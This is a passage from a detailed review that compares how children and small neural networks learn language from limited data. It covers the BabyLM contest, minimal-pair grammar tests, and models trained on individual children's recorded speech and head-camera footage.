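BabyLM's rules in effect make models start with random parameters, because any earlier training on language would count towards the limit. But people have already chosen the network's structure and how it learns, so it doesn't start from nothing, and neither does a newborn, whose brain evolution has shaped.

Pandey and colleagues included untrained networks to measure how much training improved performance. These scored lowest, and scores rose as the number of training images increased from 1,250 to 10,000 and then 80,000. Scores also depended on the network's structure. A convolutional network, whose design assumes that nearby parts of an image are related, scored 7.3% higher than their main network after training on the same images. An untrained network is therefore a reasonable baseline, but different untrained networks start with different priors, and none is the obvious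 counterpart of a newborn.

### A "species-fair" test

Fair training isn't enough if the test favours one side. Pandey and colleagues tested their networks by training an extra layer on labelled pictures of two objects. In the main version, these pictures covered 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, whereas the chicks had seen their object from only one range and had no labels. The networks also matched the chicks when the extra layer learned from a single range, which makes the result more convincing, but they still had the advantage of labels.

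The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) proposed that "species-fair" comparisons should put human-like limits on machines, put machine-like limits on people, and adapt the task to each. *Just aware enough* (2026) explains that he was concerned with the difference between competence and performance. A learner may have an ability but fail to show it because of the test, or may pass the test without having the ability.

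Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, applied this idea to 24 children aged five to seven and an 18-layer image network. Each child learned six made-up categories, with names such as "modi". For each category, the child saw six pairs of pictures for six seconds a pair. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six pairs, for example by saying that both objects were modis, and said only "Look at these!" for the rest. The child then picked out the modis from twelve new pictures.

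Size, shape or surface pattern defined the category. In closely matched pairs, contrasting objects differed only in the defining feature, so it was easy to spot. In loosely matched pairs, other differences obscured it. The network trained on the same kinds of pairs with the same numbers of labels, and the researchers repeated its training from 20 random starts. The table gives the percentage correct with one label and with six.

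| Feature | Pairs | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Close | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |
| Shape | Close | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Pattern | Close | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |
| Size | Loose | 56 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| Shape | Loose | 79 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Pattern | Loose | 81 | 72 | 82 | 93 |

Averaged over all the conditions, including those with three labels, the children scored 84% and the network 81%. The children found shape easy and size hard, while the network did best on size and worst on shape, so a researcher could have made either side the clear winner by choosing which feature to test. Extra labels made no reliable difference to the children but generally helped the network.

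The study is fairer than most, but the network and the children learned under very different conditions. The network made 200 passes through its training pictures. For unlabelled pairs, it also received a signal indicating whether the two objects were of the same kind, which the children did not get. The children, however, had at least five years of experience with objects, and Qiu and Leong left the use of pretrained networks to future work. The results are better evidence about which features each learns easily than about how much data each needs.

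### What can and cannot be equated

Researchers can match a model's training data to a child's experience on anything they can count for both, such as words within earshot, hours of video, objects in a room or labelled examples. They can also exclude data from other sources. They can't yet match the number of passes over the data, because nobody knows how often a brain reuses an experience. They also can't give a network a newborn's starting point, or say how many overheard words teach a child as much as one well-timed answer.

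Many of these mismatches clearly favor one side. The model benefits from marked word boundaries, consistent spelling and a highly trained teacher, while the child benefits from being able to explore, getting replies and starting with an evolved brain. If a model falls short despite its advantages, that is good evidence of a data gap, while success despite its handicaps is good evidence against one.

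Most experiments give the model some of each, which makes a single score hard to interpret. Researchers can address this by varying one condition at a time and reporting how much the score changes. For example, they can train the same model with and without word boundaries, or for one pass over the data and then ten.

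## Language models trained on a childhood's worth of words

The BabyLM contest has run every year since 2023. Teams in the same track have the same word limit and take the same tests, so their scores mainly reflect how they designed their models and prepared their text. The organizers also test some models that trained without the limit. In 2023 these included Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

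### What the models read

In the first year, everyone in the Strict (100 million words) and Strict-Small (10 million) tracks had to use the organizers' collection. A third track, Loose, also allowed unlimited non-language data, such as images or sound. Warstadt and colleagues wanted text resembling what children hear, but they could find fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children. They made up the difference with subtitles, books, encyclopedia articles and adult conversation. The later collection contains much more talk with children. The table gives the contents of the Strict collection in millions of words.

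| Source | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | 4 | 29 |
| Conversations between adults | 9 | 9 |
| Books, including children's books | 18 | 26 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31 | 20 |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10 | – |
| Encyclopedia in simple English | 15 | 15 |
| Ordinary encyclopedia | 10 | – |

About 40% of the words in the 2023 collection came from sources meant or suitable for children, compared with about 70% in 2025. The conversations come from CHILDES, an archive of recorded talk between children and adults. Bazin and colleagues point out that many of its words are the children's own, so even this part of the collection is not purely what a child hears.

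### How a sentence pair works

The best-known test in the contest is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Each item consists of two sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is grammatical. Here is an item of this kind, with invented probabilities:

- The toys on the table are red.
- The toys on the table is red.

1. The model reads each sentence from left to right and assigns each word a probability, given the words before it.
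2. The first five words are identical, so they contribute equally to both sentences.
3. After "The toys on the table", the model gives "are" a probability of 6% and "is" 4%.
4. It gives "red" a probability of 1% after "are" and 1.2% after "is".
5. Multiplying these gives 0.0006 for the first ending and 0.00048 for the second. The grammatical sentence is more probable, so the model gets the item right.

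A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail, because "table" is singular. The score is the percentage of pairs the model gets right, and guessing would score 50%. The model gets no practice on the test and never has to state which sentence is correct. For models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides, the software hides one word at a time and combines the probabilities of the correct words.

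The 2023 organizers removed any item containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the Strict-Small collection, so models didn't lose points for not knowing a word. They also added pairs about conversation and questions. For example, if one speaker asks "Can I ...?", the reply should begin with "You" rather than "I".

The sentence pairs made up half of the 2023 score. Another 30% came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of reading tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models were fine-tuned on each task first, because the organizers' own small models often scored no better than chance when given the tasks in a prompt.

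The last 20% came from MSGS, a test of whether a model tends to learn grammatical or superficial rules. The model first trains on sentences whose labels fit one rule of each kind. For example, "The big dog barked" might belong to a category and "A dog barked" might not, so the category could be sentences with an adjective or sentences containing the word "the". The model must then classify "A big dog barked", which fits only the adjective rule. Scores run from −1, for a model that always follows the superficial rule, to 1, for one that always follows the grammatical rule.

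### 2023: a small model against Llama 2

The first contest drew 31 teams and 162 models. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both Strict and Strict-Small. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer normally receives the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. ELC-BERT instead learns how much weight to give each earlier layer's output. It is based on LTG-BERT, which combined several improvements that other researchers had already published. Charpentier and Samuel's comparisons suggest that LTG-BERT's design accounted for much of the success.

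| Test | ELC-BERT, 10 million words | ELC-BERT, 100 million words | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Additional sentence pairs | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MSGS | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| **Weighted total** | **0.66** | **0.74** | **0.71** |

If a token averages three-quarters of a word, Llama 2 trained on about 15,000 times as much distinct text as the larger ELC-BERT. The difference in total words processed was much smaller, because ELC-BERT made over 450 passes through its text and so processed more than 45 billion words.

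Without MSGS, ELC-BERT would have finished slightly behind Llama 2. That test adds 0.042 to ELC-BERT's advantage in the weighted total, while the sentence pairs add at most 0.01 and the reading tasks subtract 0.018. ELC-BERT was also fine-tuned on each reading task, whereas Llama 2 was only given examples in its prompt. The result is good evidence that a model trained on a child's amount of text can match Llama 2 on these grammar tests, but not that it has learned as much about language overall.

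Training on ten times as much text improved ELC-BERT's total score by only 0.08. Warstadt and colleagues report that only two Strict models beat the best Strict-Small model on the reading tasks.

### 2024: how GPT-BERT combines two objectives

Charpentier and Samuel won both text tracks again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which is named after two older models. GPT learns to predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides.

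GPT predicts each word one position earlier than BERT does, which makes it awkward to train one network on both tasks. In the sentence "The children fed the dog", GPT predicts "dog" at the position of the word before it, "the". If "dog" is hidden from BERT, BERT predicts it at the hidden word's own position.

GPT-BERT predicts each hidden word at the position before it, as GPT does, instead of at the hidden word's own position, as BERT does. This lets one network train on both objectives with the same parameters. Some training examples reveal only the preceding words, while others reveal the whole sentence with some words hidden. The finished model can write text like GPT and use context from both sides of a word like BERT.

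In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier and colleagues tested different mixtures of the two objectives, training each version for ten passes over the 100-million-word collection. The table shows the average score on language tasks, depending on whether the finished model predicted words in the style of GPT or BERT.

| Share of training on next-word prediction | Tested like GPT | Tested like BERT |
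|---|---|---|
| 94% | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 62.7 |
| 6% | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| 100% (ordinary GPT-2) | 55.4 | – |

All three versions did better when they could use context from both sides, but they beat GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, even when they could use only the preceding text. The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't isolate the effect of the objectives, because GPT-BERT also has the improved layers of LTG-BERT.

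Bazin and colleagues report that the 2024 winner's training data came in equal parts from the BabyLM collection, a set of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by a large language model. The winner therefore did not learn mainly from child-like text.

### 2025: last year's winner stays ahead

In 2025 the organizers capped the total amount of text a model could see during training, which ruled out training like ELC-BERT's, and retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline. The contest received 32 models from 15 participants. The table shows the best average score on language tasks in each track.

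| Track | Best contest entry | Best model supplied by the organizers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Interaction (learning from a larger model) | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Multimodal (text and images) | 49.0 | 55.8 |

Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser built the Strict-Small winner. During training, they mainly hid words that the model was predicting poorly at the time, rather than choosing words at random. The Strict winner used diffusion, in which a model learns to restore text from which varying amounts have been removed. In the Interaction track, the winning student model completed stories, and Llama scored them for coherence, readability and creativity.

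The organizers also gave awards for resembling people, based on tests such as whether the words a model finds hard to predict are the ones that slow human readers down. The Strict-Small winner scored 31.5 on this measure, far above the 19.8 of the organizers' best model, but only 53.2 on the language tasks. It did especially well at matching the order in which children learn words.

Charpentier and colleagues also tested the models repeatedly during training. BLiMP scores rose as the models trained on more words, but scores for forming the past tense of made-up verbs began to improve only after the first 10 to 50 million words. For this test the organizers compared a model's preferences with people's, since a made-up verb like "veed" has several reasonable past tenses. A model can therefore do fairly well on BLiMP's sentence pairs before it extends word endings to new verbs as people do.

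### 2026: new languages and a crowded leaderboard

BabyLM scheduled its 2026 workshop alongside EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in Budapest. The available scores come from entrants' papers, which report leaderboard results from different dates, so the final rankings may differ. The table compares some Strict-Small models.

| Model | Parameters | BLiMP | World knowledge | Overall |
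|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (supplied by organizers) | 124 million | 65.2 | 50.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-BERT (supplied by organizers) | 31 million | 71.7 | 49.5 | – |
| Relational attention | 136 million | 72.3 | 52.9 | 38.2 |
| Looped GPT-BERT | 12 million | 71.2 | 49.1 | 35.4 |

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a model with extra components for tracking how words relate to one another ranked 8th of 127 entries on BLiMP but 53rd overall. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model that uses few parameters because it runs text through the same layers repeatedly. It scored within a point of the larger GPT-BERT on grammar.

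Guessing would score 50% on the world-knowledge test, so these models learned little of what it measures from 10 million words. The relational attention team's best Strict model reached 59.5, the highest in that track when they wrote. More text helped, but the score was still much closer to chance than grammar scores usually are.

The overall score is harder to interpret because it averages language tasks with measures of resemblance to people. On one of these measures, the Strict GPT-2 model scored −11.6 because it tended to learn words in the opposite order to children. A relational attention model scored zero, which counted as an improvement, because the order in which it learned words had no reliable relation to children's.

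The new Multilingual track allows 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese in total. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe a model that scored 11 points above their baseline and ranked first when they submitted it. They had a large language model summarize the English BabyLM text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. They also used a larger network and made each character a separate token. Part of the gain comes from knowledge the large language model acquired from text outside the word budget.

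The track draws on BabyBabelLM, a collection of child-appropriate text in 45 languages. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) aimed for the equivalent of 100 million English words in each language but reached it for only nine. Another 15 have the equivalent of 10 million words, and the remaining 21 have 1 million, which is less than three months of listening at the Denver average. They started with speech to children, schoolbooks, children's books and other suitable material, then filled any shortfall mainly with film subtitles. For 16 languages, they had only general multilingual sources.

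They excluded stories and dialogues written by language models because such text is less varied than human language. They also trained a model for each language, seven bilingual models and one multilingual model, so that other researchers can compare their own models with these.

A collection like this can show whether a method works only for English. But scores are hard to compare across languages, because the tests and training text also differ. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports 86.0% for a Quebec French model on a French version of BLiMP, compared with a best English score of 80.8% on the contest leaderboard in May. The French pairs may be easier, so this doesn't establish that French is easier to learn. A separate Chinese contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), attracted 18 teams and included tests on Chinese characters.

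### What helped and what did not

Changes to architecture and training objectives produced the most consistent gains, a conclusion Charpentier and colleagues also reached in 2025. ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT are the clearest examples. Careful tuning of ordinary settings also helped, as did more passes over the text before the organizers limited the number of passes.

Preparing the text differently often worked too. In 2023 several successful teams trained on single sentences or short excerpts instead of long stretches of documents. The winner of the Loose track joined each piece of text to pieces from different contexts 40 times, which produced as many training examples as 4 billion words of text would. Its model did better than one that made 40 passes over the same examples, so varying the combinations must have helped beyond the extra training.

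The most popular approach in 2023 was ordering the training text from simple to complex. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it, and most found no consistent improvement. One team systematically tested many orderings and received an award for its negative results.

The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes an exception from 2024. Suchir Salhan and his collaborators changed which words the model had to predict, but not the sentences themselves. The model first predicted hidden nouns and verbs, then moved on to other words, including adjectives and words such as "the" and "and". This improved results in several languages. The method may resemble a child's experience more closely than sorted text does, since children hear complicated sentences from birth but at first understand only some of the words.

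Results from training on images have also been disappointing. In 2023, Loose entries tended to score lower than Strict-Small entries, even though the Loose entries had ten times the text and could use other data. No team beat the organizers' image-and-text models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 fell well short of them. The organizers acknowledge that the image data they supplied, which another network had already processed, may have limited entrants' results. The contest is therefore weak evidence about whether seeing helps children learn language, but it suggests that adding captioned pictures to these models' training data is not an easy way to reduce the data gap.

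Training language models on speech to children doesn't reliably teach them grammar better than training them on Wikipedia. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in English, French and German, using GPT-style and BERT-style training and three grammar tests. An earlier English study had favored speech to children, but that advantage did not hold consistently across the new comparisons.

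### Training on one family's speech

BabyLM text mixes thousands of sources, whereas a child mostly hears a few people. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from BabyView, a set of recordings from cameras worn by young children. They trained a separate model on each of 20 English-speaking families, and others on mixtures of families or on all the speech together. They repeated each of the 25 conditions with two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, and with five random starts.

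In every test in the table, the model chooses between two sentences or continuations, so guessing would score 50%. The grammar test, Zorro, resembles BLiMP but uses simpler vocabulary. The inherited-properties task tests whether the model infers, for example, that a made-up kind of dog probably has the properties of dogs. The results are for the larger GPT-BERT.

| Training speech | Tokens | Grammar | Inherited properties | World knowledge |
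|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average | 142,000 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Family with the most speech | 726,000 | 59.1 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| Mixture of 20 families | 734,000 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| All speech from 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.0 | 50.9 | 50.0 |

Grammar scores improved with more speech, while scores on meaning and world knowledge hardly moved. Mixing transcripts from different families made little difference when the total amount of speech stayed the same. A transcript leaves out most of what a family sees and does, which may be one reason that models learn so little about the world from it. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of dialogue written by GPT-4. Scores on meaning and world knowledge rose faster with this dialogue than with the real transcripts.

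At the Denver average of 12,300 words a day, a child would hear the average family's total in less than two weeks and the combined total in less than eight months. The low scores therefore don't show what a model could learn from everything one child hears, though some grammatical preferences start to appear with only a few million words.

In a follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) studied what models learn from a particular household. They took 100,000 words from each of 16 children's recordings, drew three samples per child, and trained three small GPT-2 models on each sample, 144 in all. They tested every model on new speech from all 16 households.

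Each child's models predicted speech from that child's household better than speech from the others. The advantage averaged 0.77 bits per word, so a model gave about 1.7 times as much probability to the words spoken in its own child's household as to those spoken in the others. After 6 to 12 months, the advantage had fallen to about 0.46 bits per word.

About 95% of the advantage came from words that a model had not seen in training, which made up only 6% of the words in the test. These included names, terms for rare objects, household expressions and transcription errors. A model trained in one home has more trouble with another family's unfamiliar words, such as the name of their dog, than with their grammar.

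Feng and Frank also trained a much simpler program, a 5-gram model, on the same speech. It counts sequences of up to five words and uses the counts to predict each word from the four before it. Its results had a correlation of 0.91 with GPT-2's across the 240 pairings in which the training and test speech came from different children. Where one household's speech helped GPT-2 predict another's, it usually helped the 5-gram model too. Vocabulary and short sequences of words can therefore explain much of the pattern.

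This finding concerns how well speech from one home predicts speech from another, so it doesn't mean that counting short sequences is enough to learn grammar. On the Zorro grammar test, differences between children were small compared with the variation between repeated samples and training runs. When Feng and Frank trained models on 100,000 words drawn from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children, the models trained on speech from more children predicted the pooled speech better, but their grammar scores showed no clear trend.

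### Do sentence pairs measure command of a language?

The best 2023 models scored only about 3 points below people on BLiMP, so they may have known English grammar nearly as well as people do. Bazin and colleagues doubt that such results settle much about children. They compared nine studies of models trained on 1 million to 100 million words, taking the best models from each. On the usual grammar tests, the models generally scored below people, and more realistic training text had mixed effects.

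Leivada and colleagues (2024) argue that sentence pairs give models an easier task than people face, because a person can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing the corrected version beside it. The model in the example about the toys passed because it gave "are" a probability of 6% and "is" 4%. If it were writing the sentence and chose between the two in those proportions, it would get the verb wrong 40% of the time, and we wouldn't say that a child who spoke that way had mastered the rule.

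Children also produce sentences, and several successful contest models are poorly suited to this because they were trained only to fill in hidden words, not to continue a text from left to right. Bazin and colleagues therefore consider GPT-style models better candidates for studying how people learn language, even though BERT-style models often score higher. GPT-BERT can both fill in hidden words and continue a text, which avoids part of this objection.

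Other abilities lag behind grammar. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study by Askari and colleagues (2025) that tested whether BabyLM models can detect when someone breaks a norm of conversation, such as by giving an irrelevant reply. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. BabyLM models also can't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the mechanism for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

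Warstadt and colleagues anticipated the objection that BLiMP might not measure human-like competence. They sympathized with it, but replied that linguists and cognitive scientists had long used minimal pairs to study people's knowledge of grammar. They thought near-human scores reflect "genuine grammatical generalizations learned by the models".

The two sentences in each test pair have nearly the same words and meaning, so a model that prefers the correct one is probably doing more than recognizing a familiar topic. Its preferences are weaker evidence that it has command of a language, because a model can choose correctly in most pairs and still make frequent mistakes when it writes. A stronger test would count the errors in a model's output and compare them with children's errors after the same amount of experience.

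In 2023 the organizers expected models to reach human level on their tests soon, possibly within a few years. Three years later, the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed still generally fell short. In the meantime, the cap on exposure has made the contest harder.

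## Models trained on recordings of particular children

The models trained on one family's speech use text. Other researchers train models on sound or video recordings of individual children, which are closer to what a child takes in. Microphones and cameras fixed in rooms can cover most of a child's days at home, but they miss the child's view. A camera on the child's head captures that view, though usually for only a few hours a week. Researchers have used room recordings to study how a model can learn the sounds of words, and head-camera footage to study how it can connect words with objects.

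### One household's speech

The densest recordings come from the First 1,000 Days project at Princeton University. Raviv and colleagues put 132 devices in 57 rooms and collected about 1.18 million hours of sound and video between February 2022 and May 2025. Families had two weeks to delete anything before processing began, and could still request deletions afterwards. Their 101 requests removed 297 hours. At 18, each child can ask the project to delete the rest.

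Raviv and colleagues trained a separate model for each of eight infants. They released a preprint of this modelling study in March 2026, and the journal *Science* has since published it. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) summarized the study for the Russian magazine N+1 in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*.

The models didn't train on the household recordings directly. A microphone across the room picks up echoes, background noise and several people talking at once, so the team replaced the recordings with clean synthetic speech:

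1. Software transcribed the speech near the child.
2. The team joined the sentences into segments averaging 34 words.
3. A text-to-speech program read each segment in one of eight adult female voices. An imitation of the mother's voice read 30% of the segments, and seven other voices shared the rest.
4. A speech recognizer transcribed the new audio, and the team kept it only if the transcript closely matched the original text.

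The synthetic speech preserves the words and their order but loses the speakers' tone and emphasis, the voices of fathers and siblings, and the noise that an infant has to ignore. It also depends on programs trained on far more speech than any family produces, and a strict training budget would have to include that speech.

Each model starts with random parameters and has two parts. The encoder cuts continuous sound into 20-millisecond slices and gives each slice one of 512 labels. The labels have no preset meanings. One copy of the network assigns them, while another learns to predict them with 80% of the input hidden. Slices that occur in similar contexts tend to get the same label.

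The decoder works more like a language model. It merges runs of the same label into single units, records how long each one lasts, and learns to predict the next unit from those before it. The end of a familiar word becomes easy to predict from its beginning. After the first two syllables of "banana", for example, few continuations are likely. When the decoder can predict all of a word's units with steady confidence, the team adds the word to the model's "dictionary".

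The model receives the speech in the order in which the family produced it, one day at a time, starting when the child was two months old. A simulated day contains 2 hours of speech at first and 8 hours from 14 months on, because older infants are awake for longer. The decoder's learning rate, which controls how far each update changes its parameters, also starts low so that the decoder learns little until the encoder's labels have stabilized.

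At the end of each simulated day, the program replays a sample of speech from earlier days, equal in amount to that day's speech and more likely to come from recent days. It repeats the replay 24 to 39 times, depending on the child. Raviv and colleagues modelled this on the brain's replay during sleep. They contrast it with ordinary training, which shuffles the whole dataset, as if a child repeatedly relived three years in random order.

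Thirty simulated months took 42 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

### Sounds first, then words

At the end of every simulated week, the team tested each model on speech from the following week. They first checked how well the encoder's labels matched the 39 phonemes of English. They counted a phoneme as learned once at least 30% of its occurrences received labels that the encoder assigned mostly to that phoneme.

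The model trained on recordings of a child the team calls Coral learned phonemes quickly over the first five months and reached 38 by about 15 months. It missed only the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare in the recordings. The other models learned 36 to 38 phonemes each, mostly within 12 to 15 months. The criterion is lenient, since a phoneme could pass with 70% of its occurrences under mixed labels. But the consistency across eight homes is good evidence that a network can find most of the sounds of English from one family's clean speech.

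The team compared vocabularies using 649 words from the CDI, a checklist on which parents report their child's vocabulary. They counted a word as learned once a model had correctly predicted at least 90% of its duration on 15 occasions. Coral's parents reported that their child understood 97 words at 12 months, and a curve fitted to their reports reached 632 by 24 months. Coral's model learned nearly all the checklist words at a similar rate, and thousands of words overall.

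The team then fitted S-shaped curves to the vocabulary of each child and each model, and compared the ages at which they reached 10%, 20% and so on to 90% of the list. In the preprint, the average difference was 22 days, with a range of 15 to 56 days for individual children. The clearest mismatch was for a child called Beryl, whose parents reported more than 150 understood words at 8 months. Beryl's model reached 150 at about 11 months.

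Coral's model did much worse when it received only part of each day's speech. The table converts these shares into word counts, assuming Coral's full input is 10 million words a year.

| Share of daily speech | Words a day | Checklist words learned by 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,700 | 0 |
| 30% | 8,200 | 80 of 649 |
| 70% | 19,000 | about 90% as many as with all the speech |
| 100% | 27,000 | nearly all |

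Raviv and colleagues conclude that modelling a child requires very dense recordings. Based on the same numbers, the model also seems to learn less efficiently than a child. The Denver average of 12,300 words a day is less than half of what Coral's model received. When the model received half its usual speech, about 14,000 words a day, its total vocabulary at 24 months was 19% of what it learned from the full amount. Children who hear about 3,300 words a day, Frank's lower bound, still learn to talk, whereas the model learned no checklist words from 2,700 a day. The counting methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but only a large error would eliminate the difference.

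The model also needed replay to learn words. It struggled with one to five exposures to each day's amount of speech. About 25 to 30 were enough, and more brought little further benefit. By 24 months the schedule would have given a model roughly 15 million words of distinct speech, but at 25 exposures it would have processed about 370 million. That many exposures would exceed BabyLM's limit of ten passes.

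It is unclear whether a sleeping child could do anything similar. If a day contains 8 hours of speech, 24 replays come to 192 hours. A toddler who sleeps for 12 hours would have to replay them at 16 times normal speed without a break. The brain may not need to replay everything, but then it must learn more from each replay than the model does.

### How much of the match comes from fitting

The average error of 22 days sounds like a successful prediction, but the team adjusted three settings for each child. They used this relation to connect a child's age to the model's training:

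updates = hours of speech so far × exposures × updates per hour

An update is one small change to the model's parameters. The team set the number of updates per hour so that a model would have received about 100,000 by the age when its child understood 50 words. They timed the rise in the decoder's learning rate to the age when the child knew half the checklist. They then chose whichever of 25, 30, 35 or 40 exposures made the model's progress best match the child's.

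The researchers used each child's vocabulary to decide when that child's model would begin to learn words in earnest. The children reached half the checklist at ages ranging from 12 to 22 months, and the models unsurprisingly reached it at similar ages. The steepness of the curves is more informative because the researchers tuned no setting directly to match it. The models matched the children's curves only partly, starting to learn words slightly late and then learning somewhat faster. The 22 days therefore measure how well an adjustable model can fit a child's vocabulary curve, and are weak evidence that the child's input determined the curve.

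Some of the curves are also partly extrapolated. After 16 months, parents no longer reported which words their children understood, so the rest of each child's curve comes from the fitted formula, which assumes that the child eventually learns all 649 words. Three of the models ran out of recorded speech after the equivalent of 14 to 20 months, and the team extended their curves in the same way, so the later comparisons between these models and the children are between two extrapolations.

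The results on less speech and fewer exposures have a related weakness. Both changes reduce the number of updates, unless the team raises the updates per hour to compensate. The team thought the encoder needed 100,000 updates to become stable. By the age at which a model would normally have made that many, it would have made only about 4,000 with one exposure instead of 25, or 10,000 with a tenth of the speech. The failures may therefore come partly from too little training, not only from too little speech or repetition. Raviv and colleagues found support for this: models learned half the checklist sooner when they made more updates per hour. An experiment that varied the amount of speech but held the number of updates constant would separate the effect of speech from the effect of training.

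The team could also easily design a test of prediction. They could work out how the settings depend on something other than vocabulary, such as the child's sleep, and then predict a ninth child's vocabulary from the recordings alone. Or they could train a model with Coral's settings on another family's speech. If that model still followed Coral's curve, the words spoken in Coral's home would have contributed little to the match.

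A model that scores 600 words has learned much less than a two-year-old with the same score. Parents tick a word when their child understands it, but the model receives only sound, so it can't connect "banana" with a fruit. It has learned that certain sounds tend to follow one another. The team also used the transcript to mark where each word began, so the model didn't have to find the start of a word to get credit for it. Still, learning recurring sound patterns is part of learning a language, and the models did it from speech alone, without any built-in list of sounds or words.

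### Sixty-one hours from one child

Connecting words with things requires sight as well as sound. The first widely used recordings with both were SAYCam, footage from three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, put the total at over 500 hours, including 221 from one boy, known as S.

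In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues published a model in *Science* trained on 61 hours of S's footage, paired with transcripts of what people said to him. They used it to test cross-situational learning, an old idea about how children learn the names of objects. A child who hears "Do you want the ball?" in a cluttered room can't tell which thing is the ball. After hearing the word in many rooms, the child may notice that each room had a ball in it.

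The model turns each video frame into a list of numbers, v, and each utterance into a list of the same length, u. For the utterance, it simply averages the numbers for the individual words. The product v·u is high when the two lists are similar. During training, the model receives a batch of frames and utterances with their pairing hidden, and calculates how likely each utterance is to belong to a frame:

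probability of utterance i = exp(v·uᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(v·uⱼ ÷ τ) over all the utterances in the batch

The number τ controls how strongly the model favours the best match. Suppose a batch has three utterances, and their values of v·u ÷ τ for one frame are 2, 1 and 0. If the true utterance has the 2, the model gives it a probability of 67%. Training adjusts the model to raise that probability, and does the same for matching utterances to frames. Over thousands of pairs, the vector for "ball" moves closer to the vectors for frames with balls, because the other objects in those frames vary.

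The test resembles one that psychologists use with infants, who hear a word and tend to look at the matching picture. The model receives one word and four pictures, and picks the picture whose numerical representation best matches the word's. Guessing would score 25%. The 2024 model scored about 62% on 22 kinds of object and place from S's footage. It scored about 35% on 64 kinds of object in stock photographs, which looked quite different from anything in his home.

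The 61 hours of recordings were a tiny amount of data by later standards. A small child is awake for about 11 hours a day, so they amount to less than six days of waking life. Lake told Scientific American that current models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalize in meaningful ways. The experiment supports this for the names of common objects in a familiar setting, but it provides little evidence about the rest of what large models learn from trillions of words.

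The result also depended on one child, because only S's footage had transcripts at the time. Vong and Lake have since transcribed all three children's recordings automatically, which produced about 266,000 utterances, seven times as many as before. They trained separate models, including the part that processes images, on each child's recordings. Models for all three children learned to match words with objects, and could do so to some extent in the other children's footage and in stock photographs. The 2024 result is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of S's home. Accuracy did vary between children, and it depended more on the training data than on the language network.

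### Footage from 48 children

The largest test so far is *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, October 2026), which trained models on 2,441 hours of mostly English BabyView recordings from 48 children. That is 40 times as much footage as Vong's team used in 2024, and it yielded about 1.7 million utterance-frame pairs.

They wanted to know how much the learning of words depends on how well the model can already see. To find out, they trained the image network first, froze its parameters, and let the model learn only the connections between images and words. They compared two versions:

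- One image network had trained on about 1.7 billion selected images from the internet.
- The other had trained only on BabyView, with one frame from each second of video, or about 9.7 million frames.

Frank and colleagues compared image networks trained on internet images with networks trained on children's footage, using the same training method and three sizes of each. With the largest internet-trained network, the model chose the right picture 81.6% of the time on a test of 60 common objects. Models with child-trained networks clearly beat chance when they received enough footage, but they scored far lower than models with internet-trained networks at every amount of data. Their results were in line with those of Vong and Lake, whose image networks also trained only on children's footage.

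The 81.6% is therefore not the score of a model trained on only as much data as a child gets. The internet images outnumber the BabyView frames by about 175 to 1. A child seeing one new image a second would need almost 120 years of waking time to see all 1.7 billion. People had also selected the photographs, whereas much of a child's view consists of floors, walls and partly visible arms.

Stock photographs might have favoured the internet-trained networks, whose training data contained similar pictures. Frank and colleagues checked this with a second test made from BabyView recordings in other languages, which they had not used to train the word connections. These pictures looked like the child-trained networks' training data, but the internet-trained networks still did better.

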